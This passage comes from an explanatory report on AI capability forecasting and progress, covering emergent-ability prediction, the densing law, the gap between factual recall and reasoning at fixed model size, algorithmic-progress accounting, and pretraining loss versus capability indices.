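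$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 \log_{10} C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)$$

where C is training compute, H is the strength of the hint and σ is a sigmoid. After fitting the formula to small models at many hint levels, the researchers set H to zero to predict how a larger model will do without help.

They used models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations to predict the GSM8K score of a model trained with 10²³ operations. Their prediction was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%, while an ordinary fit to the same small models was 13 points too low. Across all the tests and model families, their method reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. Random variation still mattered, since using only one training run at most sizes raised the average error in the main experiment from 3.3 points to 10.2.

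The success of hints suggests that small models can make measurable progress toward an ability before they show it unaided. In a similar experiment with facts, Sok and colleagues found that a model given the first token of an answer could often produce the rest. But a hint makes the task easier, so success with one does not prove that the model already has the full ability.

Two other approaches use signals from within a training run. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) uses other measurements to predict what a model's accuracy will be after about 18 times as much compute. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) tracks an internal mechanism that small models must develop before they can copy patterns from earlier text. In 30 runs, when this mechanism formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the runs gained the ability. The warning typically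 came 15% of the training run in advance. But the mechanism also formed in all ten runs that the researchers had designed to prevent the ability from developing. Adding a second internal signal removed these false alarms. The method works only when researchers already know which mechanisms an ability needs.

### From recall to other abilities

Smooth growth in recall is reasonable evidence that other broad averages will grow smoothly, if they also combine many items of varying difficulty. It also supports forecasts for tasks that depend mainly on knowing more facts. Accuracy on questions that need several facts will improve later than recall, but forecasters can predict the delay if they know how often the facts occur together and how well the model combines them.

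Steady gains in recall are weak evidence that a particular new ability will arrive gradually, because that ability may depend on a mechanism the model has not learned. Du and colleagues' models became steadily better at TriviaQA while making no progress on GSM8K. In the Llama family, recall of scholarly references kept improving between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, but the compositionality gap did not shrink. Likewise, a sudden gain in one ability would not show that models acquire factual knowledge suddenly.

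The scoring argument is less reassuring for forecasting dangerous abilities than the word "mirage" suggests. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and fails when any step goes wrong, only complete success matters in practice. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time would succeed in about 3% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 90% of the time would succeed in about 35%. A test that records only complete attacks would give little warning of this jump, whereas scoring each step would show steady progress. Real attackers can also retry failed steps, so these figures may underestimate their chance of success.

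If some thresholds are real, even scoring each step could show no progress until shortly before an ability appears. Evaluators would then have more reason to test models with fine-tuning or hints, and to repeat the tests often as training compute increases. The results on random seeds imply that a forecast should give the probability that the next model will have the ability, instead of a single model size at which it will appear. For a useful product, a wrong forecast mainly wastes money or causes delays, but for a dangerous ability it could lead developers to release a model before the necessary safeguards are ready.

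The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that researchers could not yet tell whether new methods would make emergent abilities easier to forecast. The hint method, published nine months later, is good evidence that new methods can make forecasting easier for some mathematics tests. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not yet tried it on safety evaluations, and it needs either verified solutions or a stronger model to provide the hints. Both may be hard to obtain for an ability that no existing model has.

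## Why reasoning has improved at fixed size while recall has not

Open models in mid-2026 recalled about as many obscure facts as models of the same size released in late 2023, but they reasoned much better. Among open models of equal size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, rose by about 2 percentage points a month. Scores on Li's recall test rose by 0.13 points a month, too little to distinguish from no change.

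### The densing law

Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured how much capability developers were getting from each parameter. They defined a model's capability density as

$$\rho = \frac{N_{\text{eff}}}{N}$$

where N is the model's actual parameter count. N_eff, its effective size, is the number of parameters that a model from a fixed reference family would need to get the same score. A model with 4 billion parameters that matches a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

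Xiao and colleagues estimated effective sizes by first training six reference models with 5 million to 828 million parameters. They then fitted a scaling law that predicts a model's loss on the answers to test questions from its size and its amount of training text. Models this small mostly score at chance, so they used larger models to fit a second, S-shaped curve from loss to score. They used both curves in reverse to convert any model's score into an effective size, which is the number of parameters a reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens would need to get the same score.

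The tests were MMLU and four sets of logic, mathematics and programming problems. Across 29 open models released since February 2023, the density of the best model at each date grew exponentially:

$$\ln \rho_{\max} = At + B$$

With t in days, A was about 0.007, so density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. A later version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and puts the doubling time at 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's announcement, *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls by a factor of about 11 each year, so a model with 6.5 billion parameters would match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier.

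The direction of this trend is more certain than its speed. The score for a 12-billion-parameter reference model trained on 1 trillion tokens is an extrapolation, because that model would be over 14 times larger than any that Xiao and colleagues trained. One of the densest models, MiniCPM-3-4B, comes from the same research group, which trained the reference models on MiniCPM-3-4B's training text. Some developers train on material resembling the tests, which inflates their models' scores.

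Density, too, can rise without better methods. Xiao and colleagues attribute most of its growth to more and cleaner training text. Meta trained its first Llama models on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Because the reference models are always trained on 1 trillion tokens, a model trained on more text counts as denser even if its developer changed nothing else.

Still, small models have improved. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tracks models that can run on a MacBook Pro. Their score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, rose from 10 to 47 in 24 months.

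### Recall at fixed size

Li tested whether the densing law also applies to recall, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The fitted formula was

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log_{10} N + \beta_2 t$$

where A is the score on Li's questions, N is the parameter count and t is the release date in months. The coefficient β₂ shows how much higher a model scores for each month later it came out, compared with others of its size.

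If density doubled every 3.5 months, a model would score like one released 3.5 months earlier with twice as many parameters. In these data, doubling the parameters adds about 4.5 points, so the law predicts a gain of 1.29 points a month, or about 15 a year. The measured gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. Adding release date to a formula based on size alone raised R² by only 0.003.

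This rules out recall improving at the densing rate, but not more slowly. At 0.13 points a month, models of a fixed size would take almost three years to gain as much recall as doubling their size would add. At the upper end of the interval, they would take about 14 months. Li's statement that recent small models know no more than older ones of the same size is therefore somewhat too strong.

The researchers who audited the first version of Li's paper rejected its estimates for closed models but upheld this result. They refitted the formula with a separate baseline for each developer and for each model family. They also tried leaving out models that reason before answering, leaving out the landmark models used to sort the questions, and changing how negative scores were treated. The monthly change stayed within 0.4 points of zero every time, while the densing law predicted 1.17 points on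 that version's scoring.

The two studies could exaggerate the contrast because Xiao and colleagues tracked the best model at each date, whereas Li's formula describes the average model. The best models might have improved at recall while weaker releases held the average down. Applying Li's method to reasoning tests as well gives a fairer comparison.

### The contrast across tests

Li collected developers' published scores for open models on four well-known tests and fitted the same kind of formula to each test. The table shows how scores changed at fixed model size.

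| Test | Open models | Points per month | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | +1.99 | +24 |
| MMLU-Pro | 25 | +0.82 | +10 |
| MMLU | 30 | +0.58 | +7 |
| Li's recall test | 93 | +0.09 | +1 |
| SimpleQA | 10 | +0.03 | +0.4 |

The order matches how much reasoning each test requires. GPQA Diamond requires the most. MMLU and its harder ten-option version, MMLU-Pro, mix reasoning with textbook knowledge, and the last two tests are almost entirely recall.

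The sizes of these gains are harder to compare because a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another. Many leading models score near the top of MMLU and have little room to improve. Recent models also often reason at length before answering, which helps much more on a difficult science problem than on a question about a founding year. OpenAI's Pro models use more computation per answer, yet the Pro versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 scored only about 1 point above the standard versions on Li's test. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 5.5 points higher. Some of the GPQA trend therefore probably comes from longer reasoning, not only from better use of each parameter.

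Leaked questions could also explain some of the contrast. MMLU and GPQA were public while developers were training most of these models, whereas Li's questions first appeared in April 2026. But SimpleQA has been public since 2024 and shows almost no drift, so leakage is unlikely to be the main cause.

The SimpleQA result is weak evidence by itself because, with only ten models, a formula that includes both size and release date could easily miss a moderate gain in recall. Most of the evidence that recall has barely changed comes from Li's larger test.

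### Procedures and arbitrary facts

Li argues that reasoning has improved at fixed size while recall has not because models can compress procedures but not arbitrary facts. A table of the sums of every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 has a million entries and would take about 11 million bits to store entry by entry, but a short program for addition can replace it. A million random birth dates take about 16 million bits, and no program can shorten them.

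Li divides a model's parameters into three parts:

$$N = N_{\text{fact}} + N_{\text{proc}} + N_{\text{ling}}$$

Language models store facts, procedures such as reasoning, and knowledge of language. Better training can find more compact procedures, which reduces the space needed for both procedures and knowledge of language. The space needed for facts cannot shrink below the minimum required to store the information they contain.

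If procedures need fewer parameters, a model of the same size has more left for facts, so this argument by itself predicts that recall should improve rather than stay flat. But the improvement could be too small to detect. Suppose procedures and language take up 30% of a model, and better training halves that. The share left for facts would rise from 70% to 85%, about the same as making the model 1.2 times as large. That would raise the score on Li's test by only about 1.3 points.

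The argument also depends on models having little unused capacity for facts. Storage experiments reached about 2 bits per parameter, and a 16-bit parameter cannot hold more than 16 bits. Going from 2 to 16 takes three doublings, or less than a year at the densing law's rate, so recall could not have kept up for long. But many real models probably store far fewer than 2 bits of useful facts per parameter, so although incompressibility explains why recall per parameter has a limit, it does not explain why recall has improved so little below that limit.

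Recall has not benefited from cleaner training text, although developers have put considerable effort into cleaning their data since 2023. Removing junk text should have freed a lot of capacity, because it sharply reduced the storage of useful facts in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. One possible reason is that cleaning may also remove pages about minor museums and little-known researchers. Developers may also have added code and mathematics, which leave a smaller share of the text for obscure facts. Li's data are not enough to test these explanations, because most developers do not publish their training text.

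Density has also grown on MMLU, which Xiao and colleagues chose to represent knowledge-heavy tasks. Its questions are mostly about standard academic subjects, and the multiple-choice options help a model find the answer. Small models may therefore have become better at common knowledge while their recall of obscure facts has stayed about the same.

### Whether refusals hide a gain

Li's test gives no credit when a model declines to answer, so a newer model could recall more facts than an older one and still get the same score. Li attributes most of the roughly 12-point drop between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.8 to refusals. If open models have also started refusing more often, the refusals could hide a real gain of several points.

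However, refusals are very unlikely to hide gains at the densing rate. The densing law predicts a rise of about 42 points over the 32 months that the data cover. To hide a rise that large, a typical open model from 2026 would have to be able to answer around 40% of all the questions correctly but refuse to do so.

The first version of the paper provides another check, because it penalized wrong answers and so favored cautious models. If newer models had been replacing wrong guesses with refusals, scores under that penalty should have risen over time. But the estimated change was −0.10 points a month, and the auditors still found no clear trend after removing the floor that had weakened the penalty.

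A more direct test would compare models of the same size from different years and require each one to answer every question. Lucky guesses would add some noise, but differences in how often models decline to answer would matter much less.

### Experiments on parameters and data

Released models differ in too many ways to show why recall and reasoning have diverged, but controlled experiments can vary one thing at a time. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues, 2025) tested how best to divide a fixed amount of training compute between parameters and data. Halving the parameter count, for example, leaves enough compute to train on twice as much text.

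In one study, researchers trained models with 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine levels of compute, then measured the loss on correct answers to knowledge questions and programming tasks. At the same compute, the best model for knowledge questions was larger and trained on less text than the best model for programming.

Roberts and colleagues' usual training text contained almost three times as much factual material as code, which might have explained why knowledge needed larger models than code. To check this, they varied the share of factual text from 22% to 85% and the share of code from 11% to over 80%. Increasing either share shifted the best balance between model size and training data for that skill toward larger models. But when the shares were equal, knowledge still needed more parameters than code, and the number it needed grew faster as its share increased. Roberts and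 colleagues suggest this is because facts are harder to compress.

Because of limited resources, the experiments with different mixtures used only the smallest level of compute, 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. Programming is only one kind of reasoning, and some of the knowledge tests, such as MMLU, measure more than recall. The results are good evidence that the two skills have different needs, but not that the difference is equally large in leading models.

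They also suggest a reason for the historical trend. Between Llama 1 and Llama 3, Meta increased its training text more than tenfold while keeping some models about the same size. If reasoning in general behaves like programming, more text per parameter should have improved reasoning more than recall. Small models would then have become much better at reasoning without becoming much better at recalling obscure facts, even if nobody had found a more compact way to store procedures.

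### Experiments on experts

Mixture-of-experts models provide another way to separate recall from reasoning, because adding experts increases the total parameter count with little extra computation per token. *Mixture of Parrots*, whose phone-book experiment showed that memorization depends on total parameters, also tested reasoning by having models find the shortest path between two points in a network of 50. Adding experts helped little, while widening a dense model consistently improved its accuracy.

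The paper also proves that a one-layer network needs a minimum width to determine whether a single intermediate point connects two others, and that adding experts can't make up for too little width. Adding experts does help with looking up a stored item, because each expert can store part of the collection and the network needs to use only the relevant one.

The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained models on about 65 billion tokens of ordinary or mathematical text. On five tests of world knowledge, including TriviaQA, mixture-of-experts models roughly matched dense models with the same total parameter count. They did worse than those dense models on mathematics and commonsense reasoning, where their scores depended more on active parameters. The models were small by current standards, and their training text included practice questions from some of the tests.

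Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a similar difference between memorization and reasoning when they held training compute fixed. Memorization improved with more total parameters, whereas reasoning was best at a particular ratio of training tokens to parameters. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more computation per token reasoned better.

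The spread of mixture-of-experts designs can't explain why reasoning has improved faster than recall at a given total size. Extra experts add more to recall than to reasoning, so the spread of these designs should have had the opposite effect. Li's result also held after controlling for whether a model used a mixture of experts.

### Small models and distillation

Some small models now combine strong reasoning with little stored knowledge. Qwen3 8B, for example, is trained to reason before answering, but it scored far below the older Llama 3.1 8B in Smith and colleagues' test of scholarly references. Among closed models, GPT-4o-mini scored 55.4% on Li's test, below the 62.2% of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model it replaced. OpenAI has not published either model's size, so GPT-4o-mini may have scored lower because it is smaller.

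Developers often improve small models through distillation, which trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". A student can learn a general method from the teacher's worked solutions and apply it to new problems. It can learn an arbitrary fact only if that fact appears in its training examples and the student has room to store it. Distillation should therefore transfer reasoning more easily than obscure knowledge, though none of these experiments tests that directly.

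Distillation does not always make better use of parameters, even on reasoning tests. Xiao and colleagues compared several smaller Llama and Gemma models with the larger models they were made from, either by distillation or by pruning, which removes parts of a network. Only Gemma 2 9B had a higher density than the larger model. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the others had too little training after compression.

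### Forecasting one score from another

A forecast of recall should rely mainly on parameter count, while a forecast of reasoning also needs the release date. If past trends continued, a model with 30 billion parameters released a year after another of the same size would score about 24 points higher on GPQA Diamond but only 1 or 2 points higher on Li's test. Raising the recall score by 15 points would take a model about ten times larger, or nearly ten years of progress at the measured rate. The GPQA trend must slow as scores approach 100%, so it is useful only for short forecasts.

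Reasoning scores can be a very poor guide to how many facts a model knows, and recall scores to how well it reasons. GPT-4.1 scored 77.2% on Li's recall test, slightly above GPT-5 with thinking at 76.5%, although GPT-5 is much stronger at reasoning. Similarly, a new small model that matches an older large one on GPQA may not know as many facts. The difference matters most when the model has to work from memory, because with a search tool a small model can look up much of what it does not store.

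The same problem affects how developers choose a model's size. They often pick the size that gives the lowest loss on text kept out of training. When Roberts and colleagues measured this loss on web text instead of code, the best parameter count changed by more than 30% at their smallest level of compute and by more than 10% at the three largest. A developer who measures loss mostly on code could therefore choose a model that is too small to recall facts well.

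## How much of the gain in capability comes from scale

At a fixed model size, recall has hardly changed since 2023 while reasoning has improved a great deal, so scale explains much more of the progress in recall than in reasoning. Researchers usually estimate scale's share of the overall gain by comparing models' capability with their training compute and attributing whatever compute does not explain to better algorithms. Their estimates of algorithmic progress range from none to sixtyfold a year, depending on which models they compare and how much compute those models used.

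### Growth accounting

The method resembles one that economists use to explain economic growth. They measure how much labor and capital an economy has added, and attribute the growth that remains to technology. The simplest version for AI treats better algorithms as equivalent to more compute:

$$E = A \times T$$

T is training compute, A is the efficiency of current algorithms relative to those of some starting year, and E is effective compute, the amount the old algorithms would have needed for the same result. If a model reaches a certain score with 10²² operations and the old algorithms would have needed 10²³, then A is 10. "Algorithms" is a loose label, because A covers the improvement that training compute doesn't explain, which includes the effect of better training text.

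Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known early estimate in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), using hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 2.8 a year. Over the whole period, it fell by a factor of roughly 22,000, while training compute grew about ten-million-fold.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, published in December 2025 by Ho and another group of colleagues, puts models and tests on a common scale and estimates a rate of about sixfold a year. One reason for the higher figure may be that test scores can reflect improvements in post-training that a measure of text prediction misses.

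Aaron Scher's estimate from the same month, 16-fold to 60-fold a year, is for "catch-up" progress, meaning the rate of decline in the compute needed to match an existing level of capability. The main objection is that a later developer can train a small model on a stronger model's outputs, and the estimate leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model. Later developers also know which tests they need to do well on. The estimate therefore applies to reproducing a result, and the compute needed for that may fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. The densing law has a similar weakness.

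These rates imply very different shares of the growth in effective compute coming from algorithms. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so we can calculate each share by taking logarithms.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Algorithms' share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8-fold | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 56% |
| Catch-up, low end | 16-fold | 66% |
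| Catch-up, high end | 60-fold | 74% |

Even the lowest of these figures could be too high. Developers with better methods have often had more compute too, so comparing released models may not separate the effects of the two. Whitfill argued in a 2025 analysis that correcting for this might cut the 2024 estimate of total progress by about a factor of ten.

### Gains that grow with compute

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations. They took a small modern transformer, reversed one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements, such as newer optimizers and ways of encoding word order, each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

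The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the dominant kind of language model before the transformer appeared in 2017, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Generous estimates for three things they didn't test (mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better tokenizers) raised the total to about 76-fold, still almost 300 times smaller than the gain they were looking for.

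They found most of the missing gain by training both kinds of network at several sizes. To reach a fairly high loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, but to reach a lower one it needed 29 times as much. The transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, so its advantage has no single value. Suppose the avoidable loss falls as T^(−a) for the LSTM and as T^(−b) for the transformer, with b larger than a. Setting the two losses equal gives

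$$\frac{T_{\text{LSTM}}}{T} \propto T^{\,b/a-1}$$

where T is the transformer's compute and T_LSTM is what the LSTM would need to match it. The ratio keeps growing as T does, even if nobody invents anything after 2017.

Another gain that depends on scale came from dividing compute better between parameters and data. According to OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws, most additional compute should go into larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that parameters and training text should grow together. The two methods divide compute in nearly the same way at the scale of the 2020 experiments but diverge at larger scales.

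Extrapolating to a typical compute budget for 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimated these gains over an LSTM:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold |
| From the 2020 recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold |
| Changes whose benefit doesn't depend on scale | 2.6-fold |
| **All together** | **about 3,360-fold** |

The first two rows make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the decade of algorithmic progress might have produced only about a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give.

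The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. In a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by about 63% a year. This growth comes entirely from the increase in compute. Relative to ordinary dense transformers, the same models are always twice as efficient, so their rate of algorithmic progress is zero.

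The exact figures are uncertain. The 352-fold gain extrapolates far beyond these experiments, whose largest network had 29 million parameters, and a small change in the LSTM's measured exponent would alter it considerably. Few people have tried to tune large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is more secure because it appeared within the measured range.

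Companies can reduce this problem by comparing methods that are only a year apart. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the second model, so the new methods appear to be 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company tries the new methods at the 2025 budget, they might only match what the old ones would do with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a 2.5-fold gain. The difference between the two estimates comes from having more compute. Davidson argues that this difference is probably small over such short intervals, whereas Gundlach and colleagues' comparison covers more than a decade.

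### Better text or better models

Gundlach and colleagues did not test the effect of training data themselves, but Patel and Han (2026) did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They collected one public model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with combinations of recipe and text. At 10¹⁹ training operations, the newer text improved compute efficiency 12-fold and the newer recipes improved it 3.7-fold.

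If the two multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. That is well below Ho and colleagues' estimates, as expected if many innovations help less at small scale. The experiments also left out post-training.

The 12-fold gain is specific to Patel and Han's ten benchmarks, which are fairly easy and mostly multiple choice. Patel and Han could not compare losses, because the loss depends on which text a model has seen. Training on text that resembles the test questions would raise these scores without necessarily helping a model recall obscure facts, so "better data" could account for much of the progress on one set of tests and very little on another.

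### When the shares are undefined

Growth accounting gives a definite answer because it assumes that algorithms and compute multiply each other. A different formula shows what can happen when each needs the other:

$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Here C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, all in arbitrary units. The smaller of A and T sets the first factor, so better algorithms have no effect until there is enough compute to use them.

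| Algorithms (A) | Compute (T) | Capability (C) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose compute and algorithms both improve from 1 to 10, and capability rises from 1 to 100. If we count compute first, it multiplies capability by 10 and algorithms multiply it by another 10, so each gets half the credit. If we count algorithms first, they add nothing while compute is still at 1, and compute gets credit for the whole hundredfold gain. Because both rose together, the data don't favor either order. Averaging the two orders gives algorithms 25% of the credit, but averaging is only a convention.

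We can still estimate what capability would have been without the new algorithms or the added compute. With the old algorithms, it would have reached 10 instead of 100, a tenfold loss. With the old compute, it would have stayed at 1, a hundredfold loss. These losses multiply to more than the whole hundredfold gain because each includes the part that required both changes.

Compute looks more important in this example partly because it appears twice in the formula, and nobody has shown that real models follow a similar formula. But the same problem of assigning credit arises in Gundlach and colleagues' results. Transformers helped far more at 2023 compute levels than at 2012 levels, and it is arbitrary whether to credit the difference to the invention of transformers or to the extra compute.

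### Pre-training loss and overall capability

A more direct approach is to ask how well pre-training alone predicts what a finished model can do. OpenAI released the figures needed for this in November 2026. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most other methods make use of intelligence that comes from training a model to predict text, and therefore proposes tracking progress by log-perplexity, another name for the pre-training loss. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

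Jared Kaplan, whose group published the 2020 scaling laws and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied two weeks later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds afterwards.

Kaplan compared loss with a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, which merges many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's version also includes internal tests, as the note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. Such an index assigns each model an ability θ and each test item a difficulty b, and assumes that the chance of success is

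$$\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

where σ is a sigmoid and a is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. The units are arbitrary. On a mathematics index built to be comparable with its main one, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The table combines Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with the SimpleQA scores OpenAI published for those models.

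| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability index | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 38% |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 47% |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 49% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 62.5% |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. GPT-4.5 was a larger model without that training. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, a bigger improvement than OpenAI's models typically made in a year at the time. It also scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o on the index and 24 points higher on SimpleQA. o3's loss was nearly the same as GPT-4o's, but it scored 22 points higher on the index and 11 points higher on SimpleQA.

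GPT-4.5 recalled more facts than o3, although o3 was much more capable overall. This fits the evidence that recall depends mainly on size, and that thinking helps a model retrieve facts it has already stored. Refusals do not explain the difference in recall. The o1 model declined about 9% of the questions, and would have scored only about 56% even if it had answered those correctly.

Claude models show a similar separation between loss and index score. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index. This 10-point gain therefore came with hardly any improvement in pre-training, and it is as large as the gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

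These comparisons are strong evidence that loss alone cannot predict capability, but they don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The reasoning models also use far more computation per answer, and developers may have changed other parts of post-training between releases. Seven models from two companies are too few to estimate how many index points correspond to a given drop in loss.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that OpenAI measured the loss figures on text from its own codebase. The figures therefore probably reflect programming more than knowledge of the world. Roberts and colleagues found that the best model size depends on whether loss is measured on code or on web text. Kaplan notes that developers can shift the measured loss by changing the training mixture or the format of the evaluation. Anthropic measures loss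 on its own code, so only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

### The acceleration of 2024

Capability began to improve faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of progress by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results and checking how well each predicted the results of later models. Three had clearly sped up: the general index, a mathematics index, and the length of tasks that models can complete half the time, which the evaluation group METR tracks.

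The best fit for those three used separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. Reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, from a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent reinforcement learning has not targeted those conditions. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

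Epoch AI cautions that the three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, which are well suited to reinforcement learning because a computer can check the answers. Factual questions with fixed answers are also easy to check, but learning to reason does not teach a model facts it lacks.

OpenAI's loss hardly changed during this acceleration. The Don't Worry About the Vase post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that pre-training differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. However, OpenAI changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, and the published figures could hide some improvement if they do not correct for the change.

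The timing of Anthropic's progress supports the same explanation. A November 2026 entry in the running series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024) argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI's models. Anthropic's rate of progress also roughly doubled, but only in late 2025. If each company sped up once, after it began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, that training could explain both changes without a general increase in the pace of research. However, the data for a single company are sparse, and others attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI agents helping with research.

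In 2026, loss and capability diverged in the opposite direction. Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures and found that loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The general capability indices showed no corresponding change in trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model with much better pre-training might gain less from thinking at length than its predecessors did, which would leave its total score close to the old trend.

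A sudden drop in loss also doesn't show that research has accelerated. The LessWrong user gw, in *gw's Shortform* (2026), suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied the accumulated research and spare compute all at once. If so, the slow period was the anomaly, and fitting separate lines before and after the break exaggerates the change.

### The case for scale and its limits

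The best argument for scale is that most other sources of progress depend on it. The transformer was a modest improvement at the compute levels of 2012 but an enormous one at those of 2023. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers that a model already produces occasionally, so it needs a capable pre-trained model to start from. It also uses training compute, and so do the experiments researchers run to find better algorithms. An innovation that helps only large models may look useless if researchers can test it only on small ones.

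Companies' spending is consistent with this. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Some of this money pays for serving customers, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in compute for training and research.

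Scale alone would not have produced current models. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate that a developer using 2012 methods would have needed thousands of times as much compute to match a 2023 model. Ho and Arden Berg estimated in 2025 that the later shift to reasoning models improved capability about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though at a much higher cost per answer. GPT-4.5, whose developer invested mainly in making the model larger, recalled far more facts than o3 but was considerably less capable.

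Kaplan's account of Anthropic's own models is even harder to reconcile with the idea that scale is sufficient. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. By the usual rule of thumb, 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on about 33 trillion tokens. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the limit includes reinforcement learning, though a reply there points out that the largest Claude models may have exceeded it.

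Outside estimates put the training compute of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year after that, a leading model three years later would have used about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations, well over ten times Kaplan's figure. Kaplan adds that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have usually been too high. Growth accounting relies on such estimates for closed models. If they are too high for recent models, it attributes gains to compute that actually came from algorithms.

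Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can use most of its extra compute for experiments and keep each final training run fairly small. Capability would then rise mainly through better algorithms, but the rate of improvement would depend on how much compute researchers had. Nobody outside the companies can yet estimate how much a shortage of compute would slow that research. Davidson asks developers to publish how well each year's new methods perform at the previous year's compute budget, which would provide a useful part of the evidence.
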